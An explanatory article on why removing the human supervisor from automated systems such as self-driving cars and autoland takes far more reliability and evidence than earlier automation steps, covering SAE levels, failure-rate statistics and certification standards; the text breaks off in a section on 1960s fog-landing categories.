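# Why removing the human supervisor from an automated system costs far more than the steps before it

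## Levels of automation and what the human supervisor contributes

Automation means giving a machine, usually a computer, a task that a person used to do. The machine seldom takes over the whole task. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course while two pilots sit at the controls, and some cars steer themselves along a motorway while the driver watches the road. Engineers rank such systems by which parts of the task the machine does and which a person does, and each rank is called a level of automation.

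Moving a system up one level of automation is usually affordable as long as a person still supervises it. Removing the supervisor requires a much lower failure rate, far more evidence that the rate is that low, and often years of use in the field. Part of the reason is arithmetic. The other part is that supervisors do more than catch mistakes, and scales of automation levels leave out much of that other work.

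### The scales

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out an early scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles. At the lowest level, the person does everything without help. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. One level up, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time, and at the top it decides and acts alone. The move from approval to veto matters more than a single level suggests, because an inattentive person then lets an error through instead of only delaying the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, returned to the ten levels and warned that automation changes what people do and can add new coordination demands, even though designers expect it simply to take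 work away.

Road vehicles have their own scale, numbered 0 to 5, which the vehicle standards body SAE International maintains in *J3016*. The table uses the roles from the 2021 version. The fallback is whoever or whatever brings the vehicle to a safe state when the system can no longer drive. The operating domain (SAE's term is "operational design domain") is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and time of day, in which the manufacturer designed the system to work.

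| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
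| 4 High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 Full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The short descriptions in the September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* divide the levels at the same points, in plainer words. Levels 1 and 2 need continual supervision, Level 3 needs human driving after an alert or an evident malfunction, and Level 4 needs no human driving to mitigate risk. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, more bluntly describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

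In supervised operation, the machine does the task while a person watches and must correct its errors in time. In unsupervised operation, the machine does the task and nobody relies on a person to notice or correct its errors in time. A driver at Level 2 supervises the car, whereas a person sitting behind the wheel at Level 4 is a passenger and does not have to.

Level 3 fits neither term well. The person may stop watching the road but must take over when the car raises an alert. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), an older edition, compares the alert to a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having monitored it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, sorts trips by why a person might have to drive. If safety requires a person to drive when prompted, the car still depends on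 a human fallback. If a person must drive when prompted only to reach the destination, the car does not depend on one, and it will park somewhere else if the prompt is ignored.

### Ranks without distances

The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, notes in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* that the levels are ordered, with each higher level including the functions of the lower ones and leaving the driver a smaller role. But the scale has no unit, so Level 4 is not twice as automated as Level 2. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind J3016 calls the levels "a convention" that could have turned out otherwise. The levels also do not imply a particular order of market introduction, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a short summary of the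 scale.

The levels are ranked, but the distances between them are undefined, so a claim that cost rises "non-linearly" with the level needs a definition. The usable meaning is that moving up one level takes much more effort at one point on the scale than at another. Effort can mean engineering work, evidence, money or years. A step that needs little new engineering may still take a decade to justify.

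Some of the unevenness between levels comes from how they are defined. SAE International gives the example of a car that can pull itself over when there is a clear shoulder but needs its driver when there is none. That car is Level 3. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop by itself whenever its domain requires one, so a developer who has solved nine situations in ten still has a Level 3 car, though a better one. At Level 2, the driver handles whatever the developer has left unsolved.

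### How much a supervisor is worth

A simple model gives the size of the step. Let the uncorrected error rate be how often the machine would cause harm if no person stepped in. Let the miss rate of the supervisor be the share of those dangerous errors that the watching person fails to correct in time. Then:

rate of harm = uncorrected error rate × miss rate of the supervisor

Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its supervisor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The car then causes one harm per million miles. Without the supervisor, every error goes uncorrected, and the same car causes 1,000 harms per million miles. To be as safe as it was with the supervisor, the car would need a thousandfold improvement, to one dangerous error every million miles.

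The increase in harm is smaller at a lower level of automation. If, again with invented numbers, a developer adds steering to a car that previously controlled only its own speed, dangerous errors might double from one to two per 1,000 miles. With the same supervisor, harm would rise from one to two per million miles. The developer would want to fix that, but would only need to halve the error rate to do so.

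To replace the supervisor without letting more errors through, the machine must cut its error rate by a factor of one divided by the supervisor's miss rate. That factor is ten if the supervisor misses one error in ten, but only two if they miss half. The better the supervisor, the more the machine must improve before the supervisor can be removed. How often real supervisors miss errors is an empirical question, and people's attention tends to decline when they watch a machine that seldom fails. SAE International points out that a role on its scale is an expected role, and a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is engaged is still the driver. A system's level therefore shows who is supposed to catch errors, but not how often that person misses them.

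Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, built a fuller version for delivery robots and self-driving cars. It has four levels: a person does the action, a person approves each action beforehand, a person supervises and can override, or no person takes part. At the supervised level, the probability of an outcome is the machine's own chance of producing it, weighted by the probability that nobody overrides, plus the chance that a human takeover produces it, weighted by the probability that somebody does. At the unsupervised level, only the machine's own chance remains. If we count only harmful outcomes and assume that every takeover ends safely, the supervised case reduces to the product above.

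Basich and colleagues also assign a cost to human help, which explains why people want to remove the supervisor. A taxi company with a safety driver in every car pays a full wage whether the driver intervenes ten times a day or never, so improvements short of removing the driver save very little labour.

The product is a simplification. Takeovers do not all end safely, and the miss rate probably changes as the machine improves, because the remaining errors are likely to be strange ones and the supervisor gets less practice at catching them. Matching supervised operation is also only one possible target. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that some industries would rather compare an autonomous system with its human-operated counterpart, though workshop participants objected that there was too little operating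 data to do so. If ordinary drivers in the invented example caused five harms per million miles, a machine that only had to match them would need a two-hundredfold improvement, which is much less than a thousandfold but still far more than the twofold fix.

The same arithmetic applies to Level 3. Suppose the hypothetical car detects nine in ten of its own dangerous errors and alerts the driver, who always responds in time. Nobody catches the remaining error unless the driver happens to notice it, so the rate of harm is 100 per million miles, a hundred times the supervised rate. On these numbers, most of the cost comes when the driver stops watching, even though a qualified person is still in the seat.

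### What the person did besides catching errors

An airline pilot flies by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. The figure comes from a talk by Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, which the US transport department's Volpe Center wrote up as *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (2017). For the rest of the flight, pilots look outside, talk to air traffic control and their airline, and stay ready to fly by hand. The time they spend handling the aircraft is therefore a poor measure of what they contribute. Pritchett called the way two good pilots coordinate "magic", meaning that nobody yet understands it, and argued that designers would have to understand and replicate it before they replaced either pilot.

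Much of this unlisted work is dealing with things no designer foresaw. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, observes that we expect human decision-makers to do something "reasonable", and that this is very hard to turn into written requirements for a machine. Designers cannot model a situation they have not imagined, but they can leave it to a supervisor's judgement if there is one. Without a supervisor, the machine needs an acceptable response to events that appear in no test plan. In the harm-rate model, those events are part of the uncorrected error rate, but no developer can list them.

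The human supervisor is also the fallback, and replacing them in that role is harder than it sounds. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A software monitor can detect that the car no longer slows as it should, but it does not determine whether to brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Stopping by default can cause its own problems, as Thieme and colleagues describe in San Francisco. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a street and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the same behaviour in front of an ambulance could have been much worse. A human driver would very probably have pulled in somewhere, without anyone thinking of it as a safety function.

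A supervising driver is also a familiar person to hold legally responsible for the outcome, and replacing that person takes legislation or a company willing to accept the liability. Carmakers told analysts at S&P Global that many of them had Level 3 systems they could deploy at up to 130 km/h, but that some would not put them on the market because most national regulators had yet to make clear who would be liable.

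### Showing that the machine can manage alone

A developer who removes the supervisor has to convince somebody else, usually a regulator, that the machine is good enough. That requires both verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is right for actual use. The stranded robotaxis show why both matter. A car built to the rule "when in doubt, stop" would pass verification by stopping on the streetcar tracks, but the rule would fail validation.

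Leahy and colleagues give the example of a safety requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Testing this directly would mean running an unverified system on the road for a very long time, and the amount of testing grows as the permitted failure rate falls. Engineers of conventional systems avoid this by splitting the requirement. They work out how reliable the sensors, brakes and control system must each be for the whole to meet the target, then check the parts. Leahy and colleagues doubt that this method works unchanged for machines that interpret scenes and make plans, since someone must also show that the split is correct and complete.

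Developers usually make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for a supervised system can include the claim that a trained person will correct the machine's errors. That claim covers unforeseen events, the fallback and many faults that the developer never found. Without it, the developer needs a separate argument and separate evidence for each of them. The safety case also holds only for the stated use, inside the operating domain. Leahy and colleagues want a machine to be able to detect when it has left the conditions that its designers verified, and they note that existing monitoring methods were not built for this.

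### The thesis and its rival

The thesis is that effort per step jumps when the supervisor is removed, because the machine must make up the whole factor that the supervisor contributed and take over the supervisor's unlisted work, with evidence for both that convinces an outsider. Regulators have begun to write binding rules for this part of the scale. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (June 2026) reported formal approval of the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (September 2026) reported China's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4.

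The main rival to the thesis, which has considerable merit, is that cost depends far more on the operating domain and the fallback than on the level of automation. SAE International's examples include a Level 4 feature that parks an empty car and a driverless vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Both rank above a Level 3 car on a crowded freeway, yet either could well be easier to build. Similarly, dishwashers run unsupervised without exceptional reliability engineering. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that automation first succeeded in dishwashers and on assembly lines, where the task is constrained, and that in open environments such as roads it still needed some form of human supervision or correction.

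The harm-rate model is consistent with both views. A narrow domain lowers the uncorrected error rate, and a good fallback turns many would-be harms into harmless stops. Suppose a slow shuttle on a closed campus makes a dangerous error once in ten million miles, and the public would tolerate one harm per million miles. The shuttle would already be safe enough to run without a supervisor. It would be a thousand times safer with one, but the automation wouldn't need to close that gap because nobody requires that level of safety.

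A robotaxi that loses its safety driver but keeps the same streets and the same way of stopping would test the two accounts, because only one thing changes. The thesis predicts a large cost, and the rival account predicts a small one unless the streets were already difficult. The most promising evidence for the rival account comes from driverless trains, whose builders changed the surroundings more than the trains.

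## How much evidence a low failure rate requires

Removing a good supervisor can require a machine to fail a thousand times less often. Once engineers have built a machine that reaches that rate, they still have to show that it does, largely by counting failures, which takes longer as failures become rarer.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial may be a mile, an hour or a landing. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly exp(−pn) when p is small. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any p that would have given such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies:

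exp(−pn) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives pn = ln 20 = 2.996, or about 3. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. Conversely, it takes about 3/p trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same formula appears in ISO 21448, a standard for car functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken.

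The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that trials are independent, and that the test conditions match those of actual use. A software update or a move to another city can break these assumptions.

The test is also hard to pass. A machine whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. One with half that rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a machine that fails much less often than the limit allows. The developer also cannot keep driving after a failure until the average looks acceptable, because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, extending a failed test lets through more bad systems than the stated confidence allows.

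### Matching human drivers

In the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show merely that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

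Showing that a failure rate is low takes the least driving when no failures occur. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances, at 95% confidence, for harder questions and for more frequent kinds of failure, with the time the same 100 cars would take to drive them.

| Kind of failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | To measure the cars' own rate to within 20% | To show a rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower |
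|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The last column allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Its distances are large because random variation in the number of deaths can easily obscure a 20% difference. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would have about 99. With much less driving, the likely ranges of the two counts would overlap too much to tell them apart. If the cars were only 5% safer, the distance required would rise to 215 billion miles.

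Crashes are common (bottom row), so it would be quicker to measure them and infer the death rate than to measure deaths directly, but this assumes that the machine's crashes are about as deadly as people's. If they are, a car that rarely hits anything probably rarely kills anyone. But a car that parks perfectly and occasionally fails to see a stopped lorry at motorway speed would have a very low crash rate and a high death rate.

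Another objection is that 100 cars is an arbitrarily small fleet. Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, raised it on a system safety mailing list in December 2025, calculating that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can prove before anyone allows mass operation, and a fleet of 100,000 cars already has that permission. He compared this with aviation, where regulators can see afterwards that most airliner types were safe, but must decide at certification whether a new type will be.

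Both are right, but they answer different questions. The difference matters for automation because a supervised product can collect miles after it goes on sale, with a person there to catch its errors. An unsupervised product needs much of its evidence before it has any customers.

### A billion hours

The usual limit for large civil aircraft is even lower, at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets this target has about a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Each aircraft carries many such systems, so a much looser target would be hard to defend.

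A single unit would take about 114,000 years to run for a billion hours, and the rule of three requires three times as long without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure was 114 years.

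Systems that rarely receive inputs can be an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a day could, in principle, meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, because the tester could skip the idle time between inputs. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip. The tester must also know the right answer to every input, and working that out often takes longer than running the program.

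Engineers reach very low failure rates in hardware by duplicating it. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, and 300,000 hours without a failure are enough to test each channel. Two programs are less likely to be independent, because separate teams may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at these rates. Such experiments would have to observe joint failures, which are as rare as the catastrophe.

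Littlewood and Strigini described the limits of a clean record in another way, using Bayesian inference, which starts from an opinion about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose a tester begins with no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ has shrunk in proportion to exp(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over the rates that remain plausible gives:

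chance of s more hours without a failure = t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another thousand without one. The 30-year fleet flies about 100 million hours. After a thousand failure-free hours of testing, its chance of avoiding a failure over that time would be one in 100,000. Raising that chance to 90% would take 900 million failure-free hours of testing.

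Assuming complete ignorance at the start is pessimistic, since engineers have good reasons to expect an aircraft to fly before they test it. But the claim then depends almost entirely on those reasons. Strigini recalled in the 2025 exchange that, for the billion-hour target, flight before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the engineers already had.

### Building a nine and proving it

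Engineers often count reliability in nines, where each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. In a 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" and said each nine takes about the same amount of work. Even if that is true of building the system, the testing needed to prove each additional nine increases tenfold, as the table shows for an imagined taxi service that completes 1,000 trips a day.

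| Success rate per trip | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence | Time at 1,000 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 7 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 99.9999% | 3 million | 8 years |

Testing is a small item in the budget at two or three nines of reliability (99% or 99.9%), but it becomes the largest somewhere around five or six nines, even if the engineers work at the same pace throughout. Showing that automatic landing meets its target of one fatal accident in ten million landings would take 30 million landings without a fatal accident.

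Old debugging data support Karpathy's rule up to a point. Butler and Finelli used records from an experiment in which programmers repaired six programs each time they failed. In one program, the fitted trend had each repair cutting the failure rate to about a quarter, so each nine took the same number of repairs, fewer than two, as the rule predicts. But the programmers could repair a bug only after it caused a failure, and the remaining bugs seldom did. To reach the aviation target, they would have had to remove 23 bugs, and the last one would have taken about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

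Littlewood and Strigini report the same effect in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removed, and that only another long run without failures can rule this out. So each extra nine of reliability probably takes the same work as the last only if the developer can collect many times more failures to learn from, with a larger fleet or a good simulator.

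If the supervisor misses one dangerous error in 1,000, the machine needs three more nines of reliability to work without supervision. Under Karpathy's rule, that takes three more rounds of similar work, but proving that the machine has reached that level takes a thousand times as much exposure.

While the supervisor is present, a developer can also measure the car's error rate and the supervisors' miss rate separately. If the car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, the developer can use Kalra and Paddock's formula to estimate that rate to within 20% after 96 errors, or about 96,000 miles. The developer can then stage 3,000 errors in a driving simulator. If supervisors catch every one, the rule of three puts their miss rate below one in 1,000. Together, these results support a claim of roughly one harm per million miles. Without the supervisor, the same claim requires 3 million miles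 on the road without harm.

Betschinske and colleagues analyse a similar split for emergency braking, where a car brakes needlessly only after falsely predicting a collision. They warn that the method gives wrong results if the measured factors do not hold for the system in use. This warning also applies to measurements of supervisors, because staged errors are likely to be more obvious than real ones, and people who know they are in an experiment pay more attention.

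### Prescribed work in place of a measured rate

Littlewood and Strigini note that the billion-hour requirement excludes software faults. Testing cannot show that software meets such a target, so aviation regulators instead expect developers to follow a prescribed process. The main standard for that process is DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure. Each level has a list of objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or tracing every piece of code back to one of them. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

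| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No code coverage requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No code coverage requirement |

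The last column accounts for much of the extra testing at Level A. If a decision in the code depends on four conditions, two tests can be enough to produce both outcomes, but Level A requires at least five because the developer must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

The number of objectives jumps most between Levels D and C and hardly changes between B and A. Level A is still expensive, because an objective can take an afternoon or a year and many more of them need a second person. There is no standard price per line of code. A quoted price means little without the level, how much existing code the developer reused, and whether the price includes the requirements, reviews and tests, which can easily cost more than the programming.

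A supervisor can affect the level, because the severity of a failure depends partly on whether the crew can cope with it. An autopilot fault that a pilot can correct with some extra effort may count as major. If nobody is there to correct it, the same fault may be catastrophic. The equipment's allowed failure rate then drops from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion, a factor of 10,000. The software must meet 71 objectives instead of 62, and pass 30 independent checks instead of 5.

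Nobody has shown that this extra work makes software 10,000 times more reliable. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The system relies on engineering judgement and the record of aircraft built this way, which is a reasonable basis for trusting a similar new aircraft but a weaker one for a machine with no predecessors.

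Learned components fit this process badly. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only when engineers design a system to suit it, and that accurate reliability analysis is practical only when each model has few interacting parts and the interactions between their failures are simple. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has millions of interacting parts. Its developers gave it examples instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no complete specification to check it against.

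Code coverage rules also provide less assurance for neural networks. The program that runs a network is short and repetitive, so a single image may exercise nearly every line of it, but the network's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, conclude that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance and so makes testing in operation more important. Developers of learned systems therefore depend more on the test mileage they had hoped to avoid.

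### Making rare events common

Most miles are uneventful, so testers can save a lot of time with scenario testing, which puts the car in selected dangerous situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car cutting in, on a test track or in simulation. Road-vehicle standards may come to depend on scenario testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft international standard which suggests that Level 3 cars need about as much real-world test driving as Level 2 cars. If that much road driving is enough, most of the additional evidence for letting the driver look away has to come from other sources.

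Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenarios are not always the better way to find faults. Suppose a tester divides driving into 100 types of situation, gives each 1% of the tests, and the car has one fault that occurs in only one type. Scenario testing would cover that type 100 times as often as ordinary driving if it makes up 0.01% of real driving, but only one-twentieth as often if it makes up 20%. Finding more faults also doesn't guarantee a safer car. Some large computer systems contained many faults that each appeared about once in 5,000 years of running, so removing them makes little difference.

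To turn scenario results into a failure rate, the tester must also know how often each type of situation occurs on the road. If an event happens once in a million miles and the car fails one in ten tests of it, the event adds one failure per ten million miles to the car's failure rate. If the event is actually ten times as common, it adds one failure per million miles.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage assessment from the University of Michigan. The first stage is a competency test, much like a driving test, in which the car must avoid every collision in a set of situations graded by difficulty. The second is designed to give an overall crash rate, using simulated traffic in which other drivers behave dangerously far more often than in reality.

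The second stage uses importance sampling, which corrects for the exaggeration. If real drivers run a certain red light once in 100,000 crossings and simulated drivers run it once in 100, the simulation produces the event 1,000 times too often, so each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. In general, the weight is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation. This weighting gives the tester the correct average crash rate with far fewer miles.

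To make the traffic realistic, Liu and colleagues gave simulated drivers a small chance of overlooking a nearby car, then adjusted the errors until the mix of crashes resembled real records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's test of the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system intended for Level 4. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies. It handled traffic lights and cars cutting in, but it crashed in 79% of the runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. In about 3,500 simulated laps, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times that of human drivers.

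The assessment clearly showed that the car was not ready. It also found a previously unknown fault, in which Autoware got stuck in a roundabout after another car edged into its path, and the developers fixed it. But a day or two of ordinary driving would have been enough to show that a car that crashes every 330 miles was not ready. The method is most needed for cars close to human performance, and the Autoware result provides little evidence of how accurate it would be for those cars.

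In the same project, a Tesla passed all ten cases that the team staged on a physical track. Liu and colleagues present this only to show that such tests are practical. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Liu and colleagues' competency test assumes that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for harder cases. Littlewood and Strigini had rejected this assumption for software in 1993. The assumption is roughly true of bridges, since one that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it isn't true of digital systems, because particular combinations of events set off their failures. The roundabout fault, for example, appeared only when the two cars stood in a specific position relative to each other, and a test case slightly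 to one side would have missed it.

The simulated crash rate depends on how closely the simulation matches real driving. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the exact positions of nearby objects, so their figure leaves out every crash that begins with the car failing to detect something. They call the gap between simulation and reality one of the main challenges. Importance sampling cannot close that gap, because reweighting only corrects the frequency of events that the simulation contains.

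Developers can check the simulator against real driving. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real situations and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The two rates, 3.4% and 2.25%, are too uncertain to establish that the simulator is accurate to within two percentage points, so its developers have to improve it and try again. This method works for near-misses, but 500 real situations would almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator that never produced a fatal crash would match them perfectly. Checking a simulator directly at very low failure rates therefore requires the same enormous real-world mileage that the simulator was supposed to replace.

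Simulation is still very useful for finding faults and rejecting cars that are plainly unsafe. But it can't prove that a car is safe enough without other support, such as good evidence that it models physics and traffic accurately. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing road tests, including scenarios, simulation and redundancy. They found several promising, but none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

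### Counting what engineers already knew

The rule of three uses only the distance driven without a death, so it ignores how carefully the car was engineered. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in their 2020 paper, also counts evidence gathered before the test. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify all of these, and when failures are very rare, the details they invent can determine the result. The conservative version requires only a partial opinion, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than human drivers", and assumes the most pessimistic probabilities consistent with it.

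For a clean record, the worst case is easy to describe. With probability θ, the car only just meets its goal and has failure rate ε. Otherwise it is very slightly worse than the limit p that the developer wants to prove, which makes it as hard as possible for a test to expose. Each clean mile favours the good car a little, and n clean miles multiply the odds in its favour by about exp((p − ε)n). A 95% probability means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance required is:

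n = [ln 19 + ln((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε)

Let p be the human death rate and ε one-hundredth of it. A developer with 90% prior confidence then needs 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 50% prior confidence, the distance is 273 million miles, almost the same as the rule of three gives. With 10%, it is 476 million.

The reduction in required miles depends on there being no deaths. Zhao and colleagues also considered a car with 43 recorded deaths, whose developer wants to show that its death rate is 20% below the human one. Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The conservative method also never supports a claim stronger than the original goal, however far the car drives. It still assumes a constant failure rate, so developers need a separate argument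 for counting an old software version's miles toward a new one.

It is harder to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Nuclear protection systems and railway signals have such histories, but a new kind of robotaxi has few comparable predecessors. The researchers also suggest backing up the learned software with a simple safety system that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This design is sensible, but a robotaxi has already stopped on San Francisco's streetcar tracks, and a verified system may also stop the car in the wrong place.

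A developer thus has a strong incentive to start with a high prior confidence. At 95%, the formula requires no test miles, and a regulator would have to decide whether to believe that figure.

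## Automatic landing in fog, 1945 to 1975

Airlines wanted to land passengers in fog too thick for a pilot to see the runway. British engineers had a complete automatic landing system working by 1950, but no British airline could rely on it in such fog until 1972. In the meantime, the engineers had to make failures extremely rare and convince a regulator that they had. In the 1960s, British regulators had to decide how far careful engineering could replace test results.

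### A landing system without a spare

The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 as part of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its aviation research centre. Before that, early in 1945, a Boeing 247 followed an American radio beam down at night and flew straight onto the ground, according to *The development of Automatic Landing* by Roy Easson, who worked at BLEU from 1955 to 1958. It could do this because it approached slowly and at a shallow angle. According to a memoir cited in a pilots' forum thread, *The first autoland in commercial service?*, every pilot switched the lights on at about 100 feet, although the landing was supposedly made in complete darkness. The memoir was written by one of the people involved.

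Faster aircraft must also flare, which means raising the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. To time the flare, the autopilot needs height measurements accurate to within a few feet. The radio beams of the instrument landing system (ILS), which guide an aircraft towards the runway, were then accurate enough only down to about 200 feet. BLEU added a radio altimeter that could detect height differences of two feet near the ground, and laid cables beside the runway that the aircraft could sense and follow. The whole system landed a small airliner on 3 July 1950.

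By October 1958, BLEU's aircraft had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. Charnley, in *Blind Landing*, reported extensive tests in all weathers and argued that the system landed more precisely than a pilot could. The Royal Air Force accepted the system for the Vulcan bomber in 1961.

These aircraft had a single channel, one chain of sensors, computers and motors with no spare. If the channel failed in clear weather, the pilot could land by hand, but if it failed in fog just above the runway, the pilot might not see enough to do so.

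### What the captain could see

In 1965, the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, adopted a set of weather categories for landing. Each has a decision height, at which the captain must see enough to continue or climb away, and a minimum distance that the pilot must be able to see along the runway. The table gives the current limits from Airbus' *ICAO WACAF Workshop LVO* (2019), a set of training slides.

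| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 ft | 300 m |
| III | Below 100 ft, or none | 75 to 175 m, depending on the equipment |

The limits have changed over the years. *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, by Brown and Gurney, puts the start of Category III at 400 metres.

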